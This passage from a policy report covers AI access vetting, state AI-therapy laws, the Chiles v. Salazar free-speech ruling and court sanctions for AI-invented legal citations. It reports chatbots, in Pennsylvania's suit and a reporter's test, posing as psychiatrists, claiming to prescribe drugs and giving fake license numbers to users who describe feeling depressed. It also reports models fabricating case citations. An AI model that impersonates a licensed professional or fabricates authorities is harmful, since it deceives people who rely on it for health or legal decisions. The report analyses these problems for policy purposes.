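Many of the companies involved want stricter rules. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that someone else operates. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, although their companies would have to do the screening. A rule for the whole market would help them, because suppliers that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending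 bills into a law that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers.

The policy has no force abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US requirements could spread through trade. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American laboratories would have to screen their orders, and might find it simplest to screen all orders. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't need American customers.

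### Surveillance and exclusion

Verified access links a user's real name to everything they ask. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyze usage without exposing individual conversations. A security team's questions are sensitive because they may describe flaws that the employer hasn't fixed yet.

Anthropic also stores conversations with Mythos 5.2 for 30 days, with an exception for some customers and the same plan to let them hold the records themselves. These measures let fewer people read the conversations but can't fully remove the conflict. The third tier of *Know Your Scientist* depends on a long record, and without one, a host could miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over several months. The loss of privacy is easier to justify for the few people who want help with exploits or pathogens than for everyone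 who uses a chatbot.

Independent researchers have fewer options than employees of large organizations. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI's biology program is only for institutions. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor an outsider, which helps those with good connections. They also suggest treating a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This seems unfair to an amateur whose local university doesn't want the liability, and such refusals might be common if a university can lose its own access because of one person's misuse.

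Foreign researchers face further obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an ID from a supported country for the company's general business verification. In a forum thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, users with Saudi and Korean documents said their attempts to verify themselves had failed. These anecdotes may reflect technical faults, but a fault that affects one country's ID cards shuts out its researchers as effectively as a ban. Governments can also cut off people a company has approved. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that the US order in June affected European participants in Anthropic's program. Anthropic had also invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to join.

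Wybitul proposes that providers work with regional authorities and review cases by hand where no suitable certificate exists. Manual review is slow and expensive, but only users whom the automatic checks cannot verify need it.

### Decisions without appeal

A company that controls access to the best security tools can influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point in its title. A consultancy with Red access can offer tests that a rejected competitor can't match, and the competitor may never learn why it was turned down.

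OpenAI's help pages say that support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details about the checks behind it. OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reported being rejected after completing the identity check and said that support had not resolved the problem.

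OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since an attacker who knows which signals it checks can fake them. Sentinel Bio's wish to hide which DNA suppliers are careless follows the same logic. But an appeal could keep the checks secret from the applicant. An independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and correct obvious mistakes, and the company could publish its general criteria, as NTI recommends, without disclosing how it detects fraud. The case for an appeal will be stronger if companies share lists of banned users, because one company's error could then exclude someone from the whole field.

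### Resold accounts

Attackers can also buy access from someone who has it. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. A verified account would be especially valuable to such buyers because it comes with fewer refusals.

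OpenAI's hardware keys make accounts harder to steal. They do much less to stop an account holder from selling access, because the holder can log in with the key and submit other people's questions. OpenAI bans resale and proxying, which gives it grounds to close the account if it detects the violation. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a buyer would have to route requests through the customer's own network.

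A few dishonest approved users can undo much of the vetting. Suppose a provider approves 5,000 people and one in 1,000 sells access. If each of those five sellers serves 40 attackers, 200 attackers gain access. But a seller with 40 buyers is fairly easy to detect, because the account will be active at all hours and will target dozens of unrelated systems. Anthropic limits each approval to the uses listed in the application, so it can compare the account's activity with those uses. It would be much harder to catch a seller whose only buyer asks about the same kinds of systems as the seller does.

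## Professional licensing: AI therapy laws and the limits set by free speech

Access programs for biology and cybersecurity have to assemble evidence that a user is qualified. In medicine, law and psychotherapy, states already vet practitioners through licensing. Since 2025, several US states have used licensing law to stop companies from offering AI systems as therapists. But in March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on what a state may forbid a licensed counselor to say, and the ruling affects any law regulating a service that consists of words.

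### What a license does

A state checks a therapist's competence before the therapist sees any clients, usually by requiring a degree, supervised practice and an exam. The license also identifies a person who is accountable for the advice to a licensing board and, if a client is harmed, to a court. The board can revoke the license if the therapist is incompetent or dishonest.

An AI system could partly meet the competence requirement. Models already do well on expert tests, including one on which o3 outperformed most virologists. But an exam covers only a small sample of what a candidate will face in practice. Examiners can generalize from a person's score because someone who answers the hard questions can usually handle the easy ones, which is less reliably true of models. A provider can also replace a model overnight, so a state would have to test every new version.

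Software can't be held accountable for its advice, because it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. The company that offers the software or a therapist who supervises it could be, but only if the law makes one of them responsible.

A state can protect more people by ordering a company to take a faulty chatbot offline than by suspending a therapist, because the order stops the chatbot's mistakes for every user in the state, while a suspension protects only that therapist's clients. But the company can release a similar product under another name, and no licensing board can recall an open-weight model.

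Licensing laws also govern how professionals work, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stresses in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the counseling case. These laws hold a professional to a standard of care, the skill and knowledge that competent colleagues would show in the same situation. Malpractice suits enforce the same standard after an injury. Jackson recounts that many states abolished medical licensing in the mid-1800s, and that malpractice suits then multiplied and took its place.

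Lawsuits may play a similar role for unlicensed chatbots. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Such a suit can compensate a patient who survives and can prove that the advice caused the delay, but it comes too late to prevent the injury, as licensing is meant to do.

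### What Illinois forbids and allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, regulates both who may offer therapy and how therapists use AI. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support from people with similar experiences, and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

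An app that calls itself an AI therapist clearly breaks this rule, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a user in Chicago writes about panic attacks at work, and the chatbot suggests breathing exercises and asks what triggers them. A human counselor might say the same, and the answer may well improve the user's mental health. But the provider doesn't offer the chatbot as therapy and could argue that its answers are self-help material.

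The ban therefore depends heavily on how a company presents its product. An inspector can check compliance by reading the advertisement, but a company may be able to escape the ban by selling the same chatbot as a "wellness companion". Illinois could reply that the definition depends on a service's purpose, not its name. It would then have to explain why the ban does not cover ordinary chatbots that comfort people every day.

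The rule may also leave some people with worse help. Someone who can't afford a therapist would lose the products designed for therapy and be left with general chatbots, whose makers may have given less thought to people in a crisis. However, calling a chatbot a "therapist" may lead people to trust it more than they should, and the ban prevents that.

The Act contains a reliance rule for therapists, who may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the Act calls supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes or finding other services for a client. The therapist must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use", so blaming the software is no defense. If the therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, the client must first be told in writing that this will happen and why, and must consent.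 Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The last two prohibitions apply even if the therapist supervises closely. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states rules out software that searches session transcripts for signs that a client is suicidal, though a therapist might want that extra check.

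The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, presumably because the legislature wanted to leave psychiatrists' use of AI to medical law. But a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, since the general rule allows only licensed professionals to conduct it. A court would probably avoid that result.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. For an unlawful app with 2,000 users in the state, the maximum would be $20 million if the department counts each user, but only $10,000 if it counts the app once, which a company could treat as a cost of doing business. The money goes to the department, and the Act itself gives an injured client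 no right to sue.

The rules for therapists are harder to enforce than the advertising ban, because a therapist can approve a plan without reading it. If a client got worse and complained, the board could ask the therapist to explain the plan, but most clients would have no reason to suspect that the therapist hadn't read it.

### Seven states with bans

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. The law firm Dechert groups Nevada's AB406 and Tennessee's SB1580 with the Illinois law and contrasts all three with a New York bill that covers many professions.

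A "ban" on AI therapy can mean different rules. A legislature can forbid companies from offering therapy by AI, or only from calling a chatbot a therapist. It can also restrict how licensed therapists use AI, as Illinois does, with or without a rule for companies. A company can comply with a law about titles by renaming its product, but it may still violate a law about services. A law that applies only to therapists would not affect a company that sells directly to the public.

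### New York's two versions

In its original form, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have made a company liable if its chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime of unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered 13 groups of licensed professions and, under a separate provision, lawyers.

The bill's title mentioned only chatbots "impersonating" professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the text covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where information ends and unauthorized practice begins. For example, a chatbot that explains how to contest a parking ticket might be providing information, as a library book does, or practicing law. A cautious company would probably block such questions,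 and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate substituted a narrower text.

| | First version (2025) | Amended version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the chatbot may not do** | Give advice that would count as unlicensed practice coming from a human | Pose as a real or fictional professional in a way that would be illegal for a human |
| **What the company must know** | Nothing | It must knowingly permit the impersonation, but the law presumes it knows a chatbot can't lawfully practice |
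| **Who can sue** | Anyone the chatbot harms | The attorney general |
| **Money at stake** | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation is willful | Up to $15,000 a day |
| **If a user gets around the safeguards** | No exception | The company isn't liable if the user did so intentionally |

Under both versions, a company can't avoid liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. Both also exempt a developer that only licenses its technology to the company running the chatbot, so the duty falls on the deployer.

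The amendment removes most of the burden on useful answers. A chatbot could explain a drug interaction as long as it didn't claim to be a pharmacist. But the narrower bill does less for people who trust bad advice from a chatbot that never claims a license. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued in March that people should have the right to seek damages from a chatbot's owner. The amended text omits that right, although its title still mentions "liability for damages". If a violation continues, the daily penalty is a stronger threat than Illinois's, since a year of maximum penalties would total about $5.5 million.

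Neither version would affect the payroll thief, even though the first restricted answers. Security consulting is not among the listed professions, so practicing it without a license is not a crime.

The Senate had not passed the bill by early September 2026, so its penalties were not in effect. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that in both 2025 and 2026 the bill reached its third reading, the last stage before a floor vote, and went to the Senate Rules Committee in June.

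### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character Technologies on May 1, 2026. The company's service, Character.AI, lets users talk with customizable characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a statute that forbids anyone without a license to practice medicine or attempt to offer to do so. The statute lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

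A state investigator opened an account and found a character called "Emilie", described as a doctor of psychiatry. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), he told the chatbot he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. It offered to schedule a mental health assessment, claimed it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number.

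Character.AI told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that prominent disclaimers explain that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. This defense is reasonable when a user knowingly plays a scene with an invented doctor. It is much weaker when a character gives a license number to someone who feels depressed, because the number has no obvious purpose except to make the character's claim to be licensed believable. Under the amended New York bill, the defense would fail unless the user had deliberately bypassed the company's safeguards.

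The problem extends beyond one service. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots a month after the suit became public. Chatbots on five of the sites gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when the reporter asked. On some sites, the reporter had to write a description to create the doctor character. Under New York's exception, a company might argue that a user who did this had evaded its terms of service, so banning fake doctors in the terms could become an easy way to avoid liability.

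The state has few people to find such chatbots. Its task force has 12 employees, and its complaint system received 18 complaints between February and early May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. People who believe they are talking to a doctor are unlikely to report an impostor, so test conversations like the investigator's probably provide better evidence than complaints.

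The Shapiro Administration asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. No ruling or penalty seems to have been reported. If Pennsylvania wins, the company could comply by filtering what its characters claim about themselves. Pennsylvania would then have used a licensing law to impose an output control, though a narrow one that would not affect most conversations.

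### Chiles v. Salazar

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, used it to challenge a 2019 state law that banned licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" with minors. The law defined this as any attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allowed counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing a gender transition. A counselor who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of her license.

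Colorado cited evidence linking the practice to depression and suicide attempts. Chiles did not challenge the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. She only talks with clients, and she argued that the law dictated what she could say to those who wanted to change. Two lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so the state just had to show that it was a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal.

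The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by 8 votes to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, as applied to Chiles's conversations, the law regulates speech based on viewpoint, because a counselor may help a gay teenager accept his orientation but may not help him try to change it. He added that calling the conversation a treatment doesn't turn it into conduct, so the lower courts should have applied much more demanding review. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts almost never uphold laws that favor one viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent the case back without formally striking the law down, but its reasoning leaves Colorado little chance of applying the law to talk therapy like Chiles's.

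Gorsuch described the question as narrow, and the decision neither abolishes licensing nor affects the ban on physical methods. Colorado had compared its law to medical licensing, but Gorsuch replied that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession and don't give a state the right to dictate a professional's opinions. He also thought the history was too short, since the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates from 1976. He rejected malpractice law as a precedent because a malpractice patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor for expressing a view.

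Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but limited the decision further. She wrote that a law restricting speech on a subject without favoring a side would be a harder case. When applied to what doctors and counselors say to patients, such a law may not need the strictest review, because it may carry little risk that the government is suppressing ideas. Only two justices signed the opinion, so it isn't binding, but it gives states a reason to write neutral laws.

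Jackson, the lone dissenter, argued that talk therapy is a medical treatment and that a state may forbid a harmful treatment whether a professional uses words or a scalpel. In her view, every standard of care favors some views over others. A state can surely stop a dietitian from advising an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody would demand that it allow this advice for the sake of balance. She warned that the ruling might leave states unable to regulate harmful talk by professionals.

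Gorsuch, writing for the majority, answered with the example of 1952, when American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. By Jackson's reasoning, he wrote, a state could then have forbidden counselors to affirm their gay clients, and courts would probably have upheld the law. Jackson replied that legislatures can change a law when medical opinion changes, and that courts could treat a law sharply at odds with current medicine as a sign of censorship. They ultimately disagree about whether it is worse to let the state enforce a medical consensus that later proves wrong or to leave patients exposed to treatment that the consensus rightly rejects.

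Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar writing for SCOTUSblog, doubts that malpractice suits can substitute for regulation. He notes that the First Amendment has also limited damages for speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and he argues that a state should be able to prevent an injury instead of waiting for one. The majority responds that strict requirements of proof leave room for protected speech. If that is right, the pastor's suit against OpenAI would probably withstand a free speech objection better than a law forbidding chatbots to discuss blood clots would, though he would still have to prove his case.

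### When advice counts as conduct

The Court built on *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). In that case, California had required some crisis pregnancy centers to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, and the Court rejected the idea that "professional speech" is a separate category with weaker protection. Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar* points out that NIFLA didn't involve talk therapy or other professions whose work consists of speaking, so the *Chiles* decision extends the principle.

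Under NIFLA, states have two ways to regulate what professionals say without facing strict scrutiny. They can require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services. They can also regulate conduct in a way that affects speech only incidentally. For instance, a surgeon must explain the risks of an operation because operating without the patient's informed consent would be an assault.

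Under *Chiles*, the exception for conduct applies in only two situations. The first is when speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, is closely tied to a separate illegal act. The second is when the law has nothing to do with the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. Chiles's conversations with clients met neither test, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice.

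An older case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), suggests a different way to separate licensing from restrictions on speech. The US financial regulator had revoked the registration of Lowe's advisory firm and tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Court ruled for him on statutory grounds and avoided the constitutional question. Justice Byron White, who would have decided it, distinguished an adviser who takes charge of a particular client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client from someone who addresses the public at large. In his view, a state can license the adviser, but requiring the publisher to get a license restricts speech.

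A chatbot resembles both a newsletter and a personal adviser. One model serves the whole public and has no professional duty to any reader, but it tailors its answers to the circumstances each user describes. White's test never became the Court's own rule, and *Chiles* makes it less useful to a state that wants to control advice, because the Court protected what Chiles said even though she spoke to individual clients about their particular problems. The test is still a plausible guide to whom a state may license, though.

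### Output rules that a state imposes

A state law forbidding AI models to explain how to exploit weaknesses in software would restrict speech based on its content. The model's provider could claim a right to publish the information, and a user could claim a right to receive it, though the model itself has no constitutional rights. The Supreme Court hasn't decided, in *Chiles* or elsewhere, how far a model's answers count as anyone's speech.

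On a broad reading of *Chiles*, such rules are now at serious risk of being struck down. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that under *Chiles* a law barring AI systems from making certain recommendations cannot be defended as a mere regulation of business. Its members would benefit if courts agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also predicts effects beyond conversion therapy, though it focuses on laws on medical practice.

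On a narrower reading, what matters is that Colorado favored one side of a controversy. A ban on exploit instructions doesn't favor a viewpoint, so it might get the less strict review that Kagan left open. A law that made chatbots recommend one answer to a disputed medical question would be much closer to Colorado's law.

Some rules about dangerous advice can survive strict scrutiny. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which *Chiles* cites, concerned a federal ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. The Court treated the ban as a restriction on the content of speech and upheld it anyway. But the ban depended on who received the advice, since it prohibited teaching listed groups even how to resolve disputes peacefully. Its closest counterpart for AI would be a rule against knowingly helping a particular group, not a filter that applies to everyone.

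A narrow ban on detailed instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would have a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny, because the government's interest is plainly compelling and few people need such instructions. A ban on discussing payroll weaknesses would probably fail, because much of the information is in ordinary manuals and the rule would silence far more consultants than thieves. The constitutional test gives roughly the same result as the earlier calculation for blunt filters.

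Rules against impersonation have a separate defense, because fraud has long been outside the usual protection for speech. That defense supports the amended New York bill and Pennsylvania's suit, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court refused to extend the fraud exception to all false statements. A company could argue that a fictional doctor defrauds nobody, especially under a statute that requires no injury. The states would have a stronger case if the user believed the license number was real than if the user had asked for a scene from a hospital drama.

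These free speech limits don't apply to a company's own filters, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private businesses. Anthropic can decide that Fable won't write exploits, and a user who objects has no constitutional claim against the company. But if a company adopts a filter because officials threatened it, that could raise a First Amendment question, since the government would be restricting speech through the company.

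### Licensing bans and reliance rules

Illinois can defend its ban on AI therapy as a rule about who may practice, because the ban favors no particular advice and lets licensed therapists say anything the chatbot is barred from saying. A decision about five months after *Chiles* supports this view. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a New Jersey license before consulting patients there by video or phone. The court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't trigger strict scrutiny.

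A challenger would answer that the tradition is much shorter for counseling than for medicine, as Gorsuch pointed out. The service also consists only of words, and whether those words count as therapy depends on their subject and purpose. The Illinois exemptions could also count against the state, since a pastor or a fellow patient may offer the same comfort without a license. The state could respond that the exemptions protect religion and ordinary human help, and that a company's product provides neither. Illinois has the better argument against an app marketed as a therapist. Its position would be much weaker if it used the Act against a general chatbot because of what the chatbot told a worried user.

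An access rule imposed by law would raise a related free speech problem, because the state would be choosing the restricted subjects by content and deciding who may learn about them. That differs from deciding who may treat patients. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by running their access programs voluntarily.

Illinois's requirement that a therapist review an AI-written treatment plan is easier to defend than any of these rules. It doesn't ban any ideas, and a therapist who agrees with the plan can repeat all of it to the client. The state is regulating a step in the therapist's work, as it would if it required a second reading of an X-ray. The duty to tell clients about AI in recorded sessions resembles the factual disclosures that NIFLA allowed, though a challenger could object that the disclosure isn't tied to a physical procedure, since talk therapy doesn't involve one.

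The ban on letting AI talk to clients is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. A therapist might want a chatbot to guide a client through an exercise between sessions, using words the therapist has written and approved. Illinois would argue that it regulates the tool rather than the message. The therapist could reply that the Act blocks a conversation that both therapist and client want, and that would be legal if the therapist held it in person.

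## Lawyers who rely on AI: what court sanctions show

Illinois requires therapists to review any treatment plan that an AI system drafts, but a licensing board can seldom tell whether they did. US courts have a similar rule for lawyers, who may use any AI tool to write a court filing but are personally responsible for everything in it. Violations of this rule are much easier to find. Since 2023, courts in many countries have penalized lawyers for citing cases that an AI model invented, and these penalties are the best-documented test of such a rule.

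### The duty to check

In federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. An invented case is neither existing law nor a serious argument for changing it, regardless of which tool produced it.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, describes two routes to sanctions for a court filing. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and a signer who does so avoids sanctions. A judge can also order the signer to explain the filing, with no grace period, and most AI cases have followed this second route.

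Most federal appeals courts ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have made the filing. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when the judge starts the sanctions proceedings. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer cited three invented cases that came from his client, Michael Cohen, because he believed another lawyer had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction. A federal court in Texas, where the reasonable-lawyer test applies, could fine a lawyer for the same mistake.

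Bar associations have largely removed the excuse that a lawyer didn't know AI could invent cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association (ABA) and from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina that tells lawyers to understand an AI tool's limits before using it on client work. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 also requires law firm managers to set clear policies on AI. The opinion doesn't specify how much checking lawyers must do, because that depends on the tool and the task.

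Some states have adopted or proposed a more explicit duty. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed similar rules. Such rules add little to what Rule 11 already requires, but they make it harder to claim ignorance.

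### Mata v. Avianca

The first federal case on AI-invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline. The client's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited nine cases that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers at first defended them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined the two of them and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

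The client lost more than the lawyers did, because the judge dismissed the claim for missing a treaty's two-year deadline. Rodriguez points out that the Second Circuit had not decided whether a bankruptcy could pause that deadline, so the lawyers had a credible argument and wasted the chance to make it.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the database. It listed 806 decisions worldwide in mid-January 2026, according to Daily Journal, and 2,184 by October 10. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the list on October 12 and counted the US entries.

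| US decisions in Charlotin's database | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers, with a fine or fee award | 158 |

About two-thirds of the entries are from the United States, and the rest are from dozens of other countries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had separately listed 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by late October.

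Most US entries involve people without a lawyer. A judge can fine them or dismiss their case, but they have no law license to lose. They may have no good way to check a citation, because commercial legal databases are expensive and free ones are incomplete. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

Among the US lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, which include both fines and awards of the opponent's legal fees, the median is $3,000. The largest is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, where the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a coverup. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the country's highest such figure, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs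 to LSO* (2026).

Each entry in the database is a decision that discusses invented material, and the decision may impose only a warning. In a few entries, nobody confirmed that AI was used. Many errors are missing from the database, either because nobody noticed them or because nobody published the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal databases.

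Banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which such products gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. A duty to check the filing covers all of these tools and any future ones.

### A brief in Delaware

A fairly typical case ended in November 2026 in Delaware's federal court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court discovered that a brief filed in 2025 relied on authorities AI had made up. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct. One was local counsel, a lawyer who handles filings in the local court for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility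 for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and none on him.

A court can act on false citations without establishing that anyone used AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little, couldn't explain where the cases came from, and denied using generative AI for that section. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court did not determine where they came from, because a lawyer has to verify citations either way. It struck the citations and the arguments based on them and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

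The consequences are worse for lawyers who persist. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the lawyer knew of the problem. The lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones (New York State Bar Association, *Beyond the Mirage*). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of one lawyer's false AI citations. In October, the judge ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

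Adam Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviews 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted their mistakes than when they misled the court or blamed someone else. This is only an association, and lawyers who admit a mistake may also have made smaller ones. But judges have also said in their orders that prompt admission matters. In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined each $2,500, and said the sanctions might have been lighter if they had admitted fault early and apologized. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it also makes it less risky to skip checking the AI's output and apologize if caught.

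### Do sanctions deter?

Fake citations keep appearing in court filings despite sanctions, which shows that sanctions don't stop everyone. Rodriguez concludes from this that sanctions have failed. Freund, a lawyer who tracks such filings, agrees in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, saying, "The proof is that it continues to happen." But sanctions may still deter some lawyers, just as laws against theft presumably prevent some thefts even though theft continues.

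A case involving the same lawyers twice is better evidence of whether sanctions deter. In 2025, a judge fined two lawyers representing Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow, $3,000 each for a filing with invented citations. When mistaken citations turned up again in that lawsuit, the court wrote that its earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact", according to Reason's *AI in Court*. The sanctions plainly failed to deter the lawyers, but this is only one case.

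The rising number of cases doesn't show whether sanctions make lawyers less likely to file AI-written work with uncorrected errors, because it also depends on how many filings lawyers write with AI and how often someone notices the errors. AI use has grown, and in a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Detection has probably improved too, since judges now know what to look for and some lawyers set up database alerts to find new cases.

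Self-represented people also cite more law than they used to. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied federal complaints they wrote without a standard form. The median was 3.98 legal citations per 1,000 words in complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, and 6.01 in those filed afterward that looked AI-written. With more citations, more of these complaints would contain a false one even if each citation were as reliable as before.

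If the pace of roughly the first nine months continued, 2026 would end with about 460 US decisions involving lawyers, a little over twice the 2025 total. That increase could occur without lawyers becoming less careful. If AI use and detection each grew by half, the count would rise by a factor of 2.25 even if lawyers checked just as carefully as before. If use and detection grew faster than that, a doubling would mean that lawyers had become more careful.

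A rate of errors per filing would help. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides the documented US cases by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. This is a minimum, because it leaves out undetected errors and includes cases in which nobody used AI. If AI helped write filings in only 1% of the cases, the documented rate among those would be about one in 410.

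*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of them. The error rate fell to 1.23% with the best release of GPT-4o, in mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check. An equally careful lawyer could therefore have filed more errors with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-4o, which is another reason not to blame weak sanctions for the whole increase.

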